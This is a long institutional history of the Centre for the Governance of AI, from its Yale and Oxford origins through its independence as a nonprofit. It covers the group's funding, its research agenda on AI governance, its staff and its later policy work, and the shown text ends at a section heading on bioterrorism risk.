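# From the Governance of AI Program at Oxford to the Centre for the Governance of AI

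## Origins at Yale and Oxford, 2016 to 2018

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organisation with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its staff study how governments, companies and international bodies should handle advanced artificial intelligence, and they train people to work on the same questions. It began in 2016 as a research group around Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. In 2017 Dafoe took the work to Oxford, where it became the Governance of AI Program (here "the Program") at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The Program became a Centre in 2018, and the Centre left the university in 2021.

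### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, but Bostrom also recruited from computer science, mathematics and economics. The researchers worked on questions that most departments would have found too large or too odd: how humanity might go extinct, how far technology could change human nature, and how to reason about either with so little data. FHI was tiny for years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls three salaried researchers besides the director, and a fair amount of work done mainly for income.

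Oxford's Martin School provided 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016, according to Sandberg, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors provided 20% each. James Martin, the donor the school is named after, gave £1.3m through it between 2006 and 2012, and the school added £1.2m for 2012 to 2014. Amlin paid £0.9m for joint research on what happens when a whole industry relies on the same imperfect catastrophe models. Larger grants came after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller about machines that outthink people. FHI researchers received $1.8m in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, and the European Research Council awarded €2m for a project on uncertainty and precaution.

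FHI spent its early years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. The institute turned to AI after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, the search for engineering methods that keep an AI system under control and doing what people intend.

According to Sandberg, the reasoning inside FHI was that even if the technical problem were somehow solved, getting people to develop and deploy AI safely would be a separate set of problems. A model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016 explains part of the difficulty. Each team in the race can trade safety for speed, and the three found that a winner-takes-all prize may push teams towards haste. A safety method can therefore exist and still go unused, because a team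 that stops to apply it loses ground to a team that doesn't.

In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides from late 2017, Dafoe wrote that safety might add 10% to the cost of developing an advanced system, or 1,000%; nobody knew. He also quoted an unnamed view that the safety problem is not hard "if we have two years once we have the system", and almost impossible otherwise. If that view is right, safety depends heavily on whether the leading developer gets those two years. That is decided by what rival companies and states are willing to agree to, rather than by engineers.

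### "Strategy", "policy" and "governance" before 2018

People around the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) usually called such questions "AI strategy". The institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) described this as understanding how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends would affect advanced AI. In that description, governance is one of several influences on the technology, but Dafoe would soon use the word for something people have to design.

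AI strategy was one of four research areas at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), alongside AI safety, biological risk and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-run future. The AI strategy work in FHI's *Annual Review 2016* includes a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should publish their work openly, a draft by the philosopher Toby Ord on lessons from the making of the atomic bomb, and evidence that FHI staff gave to a committee of the UK Parliament.

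"AI policy" sounded more practical, because it suggested measures that somebody could enact. The clearest case is the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which FHI opened in 2016 as a joint venture with Cambridge. According to the summary of the original proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the centre would develop policies for governments, industry leaders and others to adopt. The applicants argued that policy had often come after the technology in the case of nuclear fission and other high-impact technologies. They said safety strategies for AI might take decades to put in place, so the work had to start before anyone could build a broadly superhuman system.

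The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) lists a $1.5m grant for the proposed centre. The centre's Cambridge partner, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the sum in pounds in *1 million grant for research into long term impact* and named the funders as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker later renamed Coefficient Giving. Bostrom was the new centre's director, as Kumar noted in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016). FHI hired Miles Brundage as its policy research fellow.

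The terms overlapped. The centre had "strategic" in its name and worked on policy. In 2017 Brundage wrote a career guide to "AI policy and strategy", and by the end of that year FHI was advertising an "AI Policy and Governance Internship". The word "governance" was in use before anyone named a program after it, and had come partly from FHI's work on other dangers. In February 2016 twenty academics and policymakers met in Oxford to discuss the governance of existential risks, and a report for the Finnish government the next year was titled *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. In December 2016 Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, FHI's research project manager, released a working paper with "policy" in its title that covered coordination and governance in the development of advanced AI.

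### From the Yale group to the Program

Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he had worked at Yale on great-power peace and on reputation and honour as motives for fighting. By 2016 he was also an FHI research associate. He finished a new survey of what AI experts expected from their field with Katja Grace and John Salvatier, and wrote a magazine article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell defending concern about existential risk from AI.

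That same year he and Flynn set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group to help researchers and political actors find the best strategy for developing AI. By the end of 2016 it had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. GovAI now describes the group as Yale-based, and Dafoe's post was at Yale, but the group looks more like a joint project than a Yale project that Oxford later acquired. Flynn worked for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which reported the group among its own achievements for the year.

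Meanwhile, FHI planned to hire a prominent scholar of international relations in 2017 who cared about AI and worked at a top American university. No one was named in the plan, but Dafoe fits the description closely, and during 2017 he took a year's sabbatical from Yale to work with FHI. According to FHI's autumn update (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017), he was organising its "strategy team" with Flynn, preparing a submission to a House of Lords committee with Brundage, and writing an "AI Strategy research agenda" that was not yet public. In 2018 Dafoe published a research agenda with a title that began with "AI Governance" rather than "AI Strategy".

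In its highlights for the last quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute announced the team under its new name, the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The Program would monitor existing uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but would mostly study future advanced systems.

A photograph of the launch in Sandberg's history has nine people in it. Besides the two directors they were:

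- Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale and was researching surveillance, international research coordination and how to build the field. Bostrom recalled that Flynn first turned up at FHI volunteering for the lowest-level office tasks.
- Jade Leung, a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford, who was working on the design of global institutions for long-term AI.
- Baobao Zhang, a doctoral student in political science at Yale and a visiting scholar at Nuffield College, Oxford, who ran surveys on what the public thought about AI's risks and its regulation.
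- Ben Garfinkel, who studied historical cases and questions of international governance, as well as the political significance of blockchain technology. He later became GovAI's director.
- Roxanne Heston, Tanya Singh and Laura Pomarius. Singh had joined FHI from technology start-ups as an administrator, and Pomarius ran its website.

Dafoe later told the University of Oxford that the Program had brought together political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers. Judging by what its members were doing in 2017, political science and international relations were especially prominent at the start. This emphasis was a change for an institute of philosophers and AI safety researchers.

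### Dafoe's "AI governance problem"

In December 2017, Dafoe gave an early public definition of the subject to computer scientists at NIPS, the large machine-learning conference since renamed NeurIPS, in Long Beach, California. He did not date his slides, and the 4 January 2017 at the back of the deck belongs to a survey chart copied from another source. The conference programme lists the talk under a different title, *International Security and the AI Revolution* (Dafoe, 2017), in a workshop on machine learning and computer security. NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security* dates that workshop to Friday 8 December 2017. FHI's notes for the quarter also record that Dafoe spoke there on AI governance.

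Dafoe told them that the AI governance problem is to devise "global norms, policies, and institutions" that will "best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI". Including norms and institutions makes this much broader than law. It would cover a treaty, but also a habit among researchers of testing a system before release. "Global" means that the problem can't be treated as one country's regulatory business. The goal is to make advanced AI beneficial, which includes more than avoiding disaster.

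Dafoe spent much of the talk trying to persuade sceptics that the problem deserved study. He argued that a risk can deserve attention even if it is improbable and the technology is good on balance, as long as attention could reduce the risk. He warned against being too sure that an outcome will or won't happen, and against concluding from the uncertainty that there is no point in studying it. He distinguished familiar near-term issues, such as fairness in algorithms used for hiring or policing, from extreme ones that near-term AI might still bring about: mass unemployment, global AI monopolies, surveillance states, and a less stable nuclear balance.

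Dafoe divided the research into three clusters. "Technical landscape" covered forecasting and the cost of safety. "AI politics" covered public opinion, relations between governments and industry, China, and the dynamics of a race. The third cluster, "AI governance", covered which global system would be best and how to bring it about. Its projects included the design of an international AI body, methods for verifying agreements, and case studies of CERN and of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Dafoe thus used "AI governance" in the same talk for both the whole problem and about a third of the research on it. The narrow sense lasted at least into the following summer. The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) uses "AI Governance" for the team's work on positive visions of a world that manages advanced AI well, and "AI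 governance and strategy" for the field as a whole.

Every slide in the deck has the web address governance.ai in its footer, so Dafoe's team was already using the address in December 2017, before it called itself a Centre. GovAI still uses it.

### The early grants

Almost all the traceable funding for this work came from Open Philanthropy. The first large grant, in March 2017, gave FHI as a whole £1,620,452, more than the institute spent in a year. FHI planned to put £1m into reserves and spend most of the rest on junior hires. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) explains the decision and acknowledges that much of FHI's best work depended on Bostrom personally, that junior researchers got little supervision, and that the institute had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy". A team under an established political scientist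 addressed at least some of these weaknesses, although Open Philanthropy had not made it a condition of the grant. The grant eventually paid for part of the Program.

Two smaller grants supported Dafoe's research, first through Yale and then through Oxford. Yale received $299,320 in July 2017. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* lists the grant's uses: two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he worked in Oxford. After the move, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £323,646, then worth about $430,000, to the University of Oxford for the same line of research. The two grants total roughly $729,000.

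A much larger commitment followed in July 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* puts the total at up to £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring. The Program was one of three main beneficiaries, along with biosecurity research and a new training scheme for young researchers. The university announced the grant that October, and the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Only £6m was firmly committed up front. Because the rest depended largely on recruitment, FHI needed the faculty's cooperation to spend it, and a large part remained unspent after the faculty froze hiring.

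### Three founding dates

GovAI has given different dates for its founding. On an older version of its "about" page, GovAI wrote that Dafoe founded it in 2018 and that it succeeded the Yale group of 2016 and the Oxford Program of 2017. When it announced a permanent office in Washington in November 2026, GovAI (2026) described itself as "Founded in 2016, at Yale University". Sandberg, writing from FHI's perspective, treats 2017 as the turning point, when "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI".

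These accounts agree on what happened but differ over which event counts as the founding. The 2016 date counts from the collaboration between Dafoe and Flynn, which continued directly into the Program. The two grants for Dafoe's work, one before the move and one after, describe its subject in the same words. GovAI used the earlier date when it was expanding in Washington, which gave it some reason to mention an American birthplace and to call itself one of the first AI policy think tanks, as it did in the same post.

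The case for 2018 rests on the name "Centre" and is the weakest of the three. Oxford's profile of Dafoe gives "GovAI" as the short form of the *Program*, so the abbreviation doesn't mark a break between the Program and the Centre. The best start date for the present organisation seems to be 2017, when the Yale collaboration became a standing team at Oxford, with "governance" in its name and the web address it still has.

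## Research and people of the Oxford centre, 2018 to 2021

### A new name in 2018

Dafoe's team was calling itself a Centre by about the end of 2018, mainly as a way of "signalling our growth to date, as well as our planned growth trajectory", in the words of GovAI's annual report for that year. The growth was modest. The Centre, still part of FHI, had five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates elsewhere, and two recent hires, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who together filled one and a half project manager posts.

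The name probably changed in the second half of 2018. The earliest date that appears beside the new name is 27 August 2018, on the cover of the team's research agenda, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018). The cover may be newer than that date, because a footnote to the abstract still refers to the "Governance of AI Program". GovAI also seems to have edited some of its old pages. Dafoe signs the present copy of the 2018 annual report as "Director, GovAI", but he signs the copy that Anderljung posted as *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report* as director of the "Center for the Governance of AI". The annual report itself is better evidence, and it mentions the £13.3m grant to FHI as recent news. The new name was certainly in use by January 2019. GovAI's *About us*, a page in a survey report from that month, describes the "Center" and its work.

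### The research agenda

Dafoe wrote the first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and spent another year on it. He thanked several dozen people for comments and related work, including Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The agenda describes AI governance as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". By "advanced" Dafoe meant substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than anything that existed in 2018. He wanted researchers to ask whether the people who build and use such systems will have the incentives, time, training and support to do so well.

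Dafoe asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading lab sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion, strategy or AI research within six to 24 months. The lab wouldn't know which abilities would come first, how they would combine, or how hard it would be to make them safe. He wanted the field to prepare by working out what to tell the lab and its government, and which international arrangements could stop rivals from racing.

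The agenda lists four routes to catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship very hard to dislodge. A sudden shift in military power could tempt a state into preventive war, or a crisis could escalate faster than people can manage. Developers could build superhuman systems that don't share human values, especially if they are racing each other. Finally, competition could wear away everything else people care about, because those who won't sacrifice their values for an advantage lose power to those who will.

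Dafoe's sense of urgency came partly from a survey of AI experts he had helped run. The median respondent gave AI about a 10% chance of beating people at every task within ten years, and about 25% within twenty. Dafoe cautioned that AI experts aren't forecasting experts. Sandberg notes that follow-up surveys in 2022 and 2023 found shorter timelines.

The questions fall into the same three clusters as in Dafoe's 2017 talk, but he renamed the third "ideal governance", which left "AI governance" free as a name for the whole field. He compared the problem to building a city, with the technical landscape as the price and strength of steel, AI politics as the competing interests of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance as the master plan.

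One technical question is how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, computing power, talent or testing time, which Dafoe called the "safety production function". If safety adds 1% to 10% to the cost of a system, developers can prevent a catastrophe with modest effort. At 10% to 100%, a lot depends on whether accidents, lawsuits and regulation make companies pay. Above 100%, a careful developer needs more than twice the budget of a careless one.

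In the politics cluster, Dafoe asked how rivals could avoid a race or end one that had begun. He suggested six conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

1. Both sides see a strong interest in reaching one.
2. They already trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance would consist of.
4. Each can check quickly that the other is complying.
5. Neither loses much if the other cheats.
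6. Neither has much incentive to cheat.

He thought AI looked unpromising on the last four. He was more hopeful about trust, because China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship compared to other international arms races". That judgement was soon out of date. By 2019 Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer were writing about American policymakers who wanted to use export controls to stay ahead in AI. According to GovAI, they argued from history that such controls were a poor tool for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

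The agenda also outlines four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest. The first would only set safety standards. The second would also rule on breaches and authorise sanctions, and the third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control the technology directly, so that no great power could develop it alone.

The section on ideal governance is four pages long, compared with nineteen for the technical landscape and fourteen for politics, and Dafoe acknowledged that it was the least developed cluster. One of its questions is whether people can commit now, while the stakes are low and nobody knows who will end up rich, to sharing the wealth from AI later.

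Dafoe deliberately left a lot out of the agenda. He concentrated on extreme risks, partly because markets are less likely to deal with them and partly because he was writing for readers who already gave them priority. Many of those readers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He declined to rank the questions. None of the agenda's headings is about fairness or discrimination, which he had counted among the near-term issues in his 2017 talk. The agenda also had no cluster for what governments should do next, but Dafoe (2019) added one to his slides the following year, under the heading "Policy". He also broadened his definition of AI governance. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) included the norms and institutions "shaping how AI is built and deployed", whether or not the AI is advanced.

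Garfinkel, who worked at the Centre, criticised the agenda's starting point in a 2020 podcast. He said that the classic arguments for catastrophic AI accidents often relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. He doubted that these were strong evidence, although he still thought work on AI safety and governance was very valuable.

### Misuse, and whether it favours attackers

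A report on the malicious use of AI came out six months before version 1.0 of the agenda. It began with a workshop that FHI held with two Cambridge centres on 19 and 20 February 2017, and appeared exactly a year later, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Miles Brundage was the lead author, and his co-authors included people from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a think tank). GovAI describes the report as largely the work of GovAI and FHI.

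Brundage and his co-authors examined how people might deliberately use AI to do harm, a subject that had received less attention than AI's benefits. They surveyed the threats they could foresee and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and limit them. They relied on informed judgement rather than measurement, since most of the attacks had not happened yet. In the agenda, Dafoe supported studying near-term threats, such as AI-assisted hacking and political influence campaigns, because many of them looked like milder versions of the dangers he expected from more powerful systems, and solutions to one might help with the other.

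More than fifty news outlets covered the report, and AI soon gained some of the abilities it had warned about. Brundage moved to OpenAI, where he co-wrote the company's 2019 announcement of a new language model and its implications. The next year he and two colleagues published a study of the use of AI-written text for misinformation. AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws by themselves, so the report is mainly of interest as an early warning.

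Garfinkel and Dafoe examined whether AI would help attackers more than defenders in a paper on how the balance between them changes as both sides invest more. They modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks, and in both cases found that extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. They called this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling". In software, when neither side has searched a program thoroughly, more searching turns up flaws that the attacker can use before the defender has found them. Once the defender has searched almost everywhere, few usable flaws are left. If AI mostly makes existing kinds of attack and defence cheaper, its effect therefore depends on how much the two sides already invest. The result comes from simple models and applies less to AI that makes an entirely new kind of attack possible.

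Toby Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether publishing AI research makes misuse easier. Computer security specialists often favour disclosing software flaws so that defenders can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers can't assume the same holds for their own publications.

In a 2019 article, Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe questioned the habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. They added "structural" risks, in which circumstances push sensible people into dangerous choices even though nobody means harm and no machine malfunctions. A race between two cautious governments would be an example. This argument is more directly linked to the agenda than the misuse report is, since much of the agenda is about such pressures.

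### China and American public opinion

Many of the agenda's political questions depended on facts that few people had collected, such as how much of an advantage China had over other developed countries in AI. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, was an early attempt to find out. Ding used government documents, speeches and investment data to compare China's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology. He then connected the policies to what AI development needs, such as hardware, data and talented scientists, and built an index for measuring any country's AI potential.

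Sandberg, a colleague at FHI, credits Ding with debunking several misconceptions about competition between the United States and China. Dozens of outlets cited the report, and in 2019 Ding testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI along with Helen Toner, another researcher in the Centre's network. Ding also started ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. The newsletter may have been the more lasting contribution, because an index of national AI capabilities from early 2018 is now mainly of historical interest.

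Baobao Zhang and Dafoe studied American public opinion about AI. Dafoe was interested in the subject partly because of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the launch wasn't very significant, but within months public alarm had changed US technology policy. Dafoe thought something similar could happen with AI, and that it would help to know beforehand what people believed.

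For their January 2019 report, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Because there was little earlier research, they asked about many subjects rather than a few in depth. The questions covered automation at work, international cooperation, which AI governance problems mattered most, and whom people trusted to develop and regulate AI.

An overwhelming majority of the Americans surveyed thought AI should be carefully managed, but Zhang found much less agreement about what that meant in practice. In an article for the Brookings Institution, she described divided opinion on police use of facial recognition, social media algorithms, and lethal autonomous weapons. The survey is therefore good evidence that Americans wanted AI to be managed, but weak evidence that they supported any particular law. It also came years before most people had used a chatbot, so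 it is now most useful as a baseline for later polls.

### Sharing the gains and learning to cooperate

The "windfall clause" of 2020 was the Centre's most concrete proposal for sharing the wealth from AI. Cullen O'Keefe wrote it with Peter Cihon, Carrick Flynn, Garfinkel, Leung and Dafoe. Under it, an AI developer would promise to give away a substantial part of its profits if it ever captured an extremely large share of the world economy.

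Suppose, with invented figures, that a clause requires a firm to give away 20% of any annual profits above 1% of world output. If world output is $100 trillion, the threshold is $1 trillion. A firm with profits of $200 billion would owe nothing, while one with profits of $1.5 trillion would owe 20% of the $500 billion above the threshold, which is $100 billion.

The idea is attractive because a firm gives up very little by signing early. It will probably never earn that much, and if it does, it will hardly miss the money. A firm that is already that rich has much less reason to sign. But the delay between signing and paying also creates the main difficulty, which is holding an enormously powerful company to a promise it made when it was small. In a separate report on this problem, O'Keefe warned that the upheaval from advanced AI could make earlier agreements useless or even harmful, and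 looked to legal theory for ways of making them last.

According to GovAI, the proposal inspired the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, to start its Shared Prosperity Initiative. In its account of the proposal, GovAI doesn't name any company that had signed a binding promise.

Dafoe's work on cooperative AI attracted more money. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), he and seven co-authors argued that AI researchers should treat cooperation as a subject in its own right. They meant any situation where several parties could all do better by working together, from cars merging on a motorway to countries negotiating arms control. As machines take on more of these tasks, they will need to cooperate and to help people do so. Much of the agenda is about getting governments and companies to cooperate over AI, whereas here Dafoe asked how AI itself could contribute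 to cooperation.

Six of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which Dafoe later joined. The group also helped run a workshop at NeurIPS in 2020, whose speakers included the political scientist James Fearon as well as computer scientists. GovAI says that this research "led to the creation of a $15 million philanthropic foundation". The claim is plausible, but DeepMind shares the credit because its researchers were most of the founding paper's authors.

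### Staff, output and advice

The Centre grew steadily while it was at Oxford, though it stayed small. GovAI's annual reports give these figures:

| Year | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | number not given | more than 10 reports, papers and manuscripts |
| 2019 | 7 | 16 | 1 major report, 9 academic publications, 4 opinion articles |
| 2020 | 9 | 21 | 2 major reports, 15 academic publications, 5 opinion articles or blog posts |

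The totals slightly overstate the core team's output, because they include work led by people at other institutions. OpenAI researchers led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), for example. Only three of its 59 authors were on the Centre's staff, and six more were affiliates. In 2019 the Centre started a summer fellowship, which drew more than 250 applications for five places.

The Centre's policy advice in 2019 was mostly about technical standards. Cihon had studied ISO and IEEE, the two main bodies writing AI standards, and noticed that leading AI laboratories with an interest in safety were not taking part. He then led a joint response to a US government consultation on AI standards, with the Future of Life Institute and research centres at Berkeley and Cambridge. In 2020 the Centre sent the European Commission recommendations on AI regulation. The annual reports list these submissions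 as achievements but contain no evidence that the US government or the Commission changed anything as a result.

The Centre had a clearer effect on AI researchers. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require that every paper include a statement of its possible effects on society, which many computer scientists had never written before. Anderljung, Shevlane, Dafoe and others published a guide to writing these statements. It received more than 14,000 views in a year when the conference had about 12,000 abstracts, which suggests that it reached a large part of its intended audience, though page views don't measure the quality of the statements. The guide is also a practical example of the norm-building that Dafoe had included in his definition of the governance problem.

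### Where the Oxford researchers went

By 2020 many of the people who worked on these projects had jobs elsewhere, though often they remained affiliates. Flynn, Zwetsloot, Toner and Roxanne Heston were at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. O'Keefe had joined Brundage at OpenAI, Cihon was at the software company GitHub, and Zhang had gone to Cornell. The Centre's influence on AI companies and on Washington therefore came partly through former colleagues, and is hard to separate from what they would have done anyway.

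Leung went furthest in government. Her 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, traced how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography shifted as each technology matured. She later became the British Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and Chief Technology Officer of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute.

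According to the announcement, dated 23 September 2026, Leung was to leave both full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would stay on as the institute's Vice-Chair and as Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

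## Leaving Oxford and growing as a nonprofit, 2021 to 2026

### Two explanations for leaving

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. GovAI explained at the time that Oxford would not let him also hold a university post, and that the Centre could remain an Oxford research centre only if he held both. GovAI decided to become an independent nonprofit. It had considered this before, because a nonprofit would have less administration and more freedom to expand, and because most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

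Sandberg says instead that the team, by then FHI's largest, left to "escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty of Philosophy had placed on it. From 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. Small administrative tasks were also slow. FHI staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Both accounts are probably true. Dafoe's new job explains why the Centre left when it did, and the restrictions help explain why it didn't try harder to stay. With hiring frozen, FHI could hardly have recruited another professor to lead the Centre. GovAI also had a reason to be tactful in 2021, since Garfinkel, Toby Ord and three other FHI colleagues still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation. Sandberg wrote after FHI had closed and acknowledges that his history isn't unbiased,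 and the faculty might describe the freeze differently.

The rest of FHI stayed at Oxford and shrank. Lead researchers and many junior ones left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Nobody at the Centre could have known in 2021 that this would happen, so the closure is little evidence of their motives for leaving, but it does make Sandberg's account of a bad relationship with the faculty more believable.

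### Legal independence in 2024

GovAI dates its independence to 2021, but it was then independent only in having left the university and was not yet a legal entity. The Centre for Effective Altruism, later known in this role as Effective Ventures, became its fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it. GovAI ran its own affairs but acknowledged that Effective Ventures' trustees had authority over it. Its own advisory board could only make recommendations, which GovAI promised to follow.

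GovAI left Effective Ventures in 2024 and set up companies in the United States and Britain, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Although GovAI's main office is in London, the parent company is an American charity with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It controls the British company, a nonprofit limited by guarantee. GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) names the American company as the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc. and the British one as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

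GovAI had first said that Dafoe would co-lead the new organisation. By the time it relaunched, Garfinkel was in charge as acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role. The first advisory board consisted of Dafoe, Ord, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. When a formal board of directors replaced it in 2024, Dafoe and Cotra left, and Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge joined. Ord was still a director when GovAI wrote its report on 2025, but as of November 2026 its *Team* page lists only the other four directors.

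### The objection about DeepMind

One reader of the 2021 announcement asked how Dafoe, a DeepMind employee, could help lead an organisation that studies the regulation of AI companies. Regulation can affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, so the reader saw a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did or avoided doing about regulation. The reader noted that GovAI's research agenda included the question of what legal tools a state could use to control AI companies. The reader also claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price, but later withdrew this. The objection doesn't depend on that claim, because Dafoe's employer had a financial interest in the answers either way.

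GovAI agreed that the problem needed managing. It said it would continue to study regulation, and that its policy work so far had been cautious and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less of it. This is only partly reassuring, because the critic also worried about what GovAI might avoid. GovAI also proposed two safeguards. No single sector, whether industry, policy or academia, would have a majority on the board, and people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decision, such as one about ranking how responsibly AI labs behaved.

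GovAI then published rules under which staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest must withdraw from a decision, and those with a strong conflict must also keep their opinions to themselves. GovAI does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations, a wording that leaves room for change. Recusal works once a decision is being considered, but it does less about studies that nobody proposes because they would be awkward for a colleague's employer.

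The published rules still list Dafoe as chair of the advisory board and Effective Ventures as the sponsor, so they date from before the 2024 spin-out. GovAI doesn't seem to have published a newer version, and it is unclear how much of the old one still applies.

The original objection is now much weaker, because Dafoe no longer leads GovAI or sits on its board. He is now one of four affiliates who work at Google DeepMind. GovAI still has more ordinary ties to the industry. It comments on AI companies' safety policies, and some of the people it trains go on to work for those companies. A similar question about money arose while Cotra was on the advisory board, since Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest funder.

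### Regulation, computing power and company practices

The 2018 agenda was mostly about how the world should handle AI systems that didn't exist yet. After ChatGPT came out, governments wanted advice about existing systems. GovAI's researchers turned to "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and especially to the security threats they could pose.

GovAI's staff contributed to a 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, with Markus Anderljung as lead author. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), the paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and that it is hard to stop people misusing a model once it is available or to stop the same abilities spreading to other developers. The paper therefore treated self-regulation by companies as only a first step, and considered licensing developers and giving regulators powers of enforcement.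 Dafoe was GovAI's president at the time, so his job at DeepMind evidently didn't prevent GovAI's staff from arguing for government intervention. This doesn't settle the earlier objection, because large companies can obtain a licence more easily than small rivals.

Computing power, or "compute", became another speciality, largely through Lennart Heim, who had first come to GovAI as a fellow. Governments can regulate AI through compute because it is easier to control than data or algorithms. Officials can detect large amounts of it, measure how much people use and deny them access, and only a few companies supply the most important parts. One proposal was for cloud companies to check who their biggest customers are, much as banks do. GovAI's researchers also warned that poorly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

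GovAI's work on company practices began with a survey of experts on 50 safety practices that advanced AI labs might adopt, which found high agreement on many of them. In 2024 GovAI worked with the British government's AI Security Institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One template sets out how a developer could argue that a model isn't good enough at hacking to add much risk, though such an argument stops holding as models improve.

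Many developers have since published safety frameworks, which set out what level of risk they consider unacceptable and how they will stay below it. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers worked out how outsiders could check whether companies follow their own frameworks. They also criticised policies that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model, which raises the older concern about racing between developers.

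GovAI's advice also reached officials more directly than it had in the Oxford years. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and GovAI lent staff to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD. Witnesses cited the frontier regulation paper in testimony to both houses of the US Congress. These are good signs of access to officials, but they don't show which rules would have been different without GovAI.

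By 2025 GovAI's research had broadened further. Its researchers studied protocols for tracing what AI agents do and who is responsible for them. They estimated that AI language models could directly affect 17% of the tasks done by an average American company's workforce, or 47% if companies partly built the models into their other software. In a randomised trial, AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. Another study found that building a data centre costs about as much in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, so something other than low construction costs must be attracting American companies there.

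### Estimating the risk of bioterrorism

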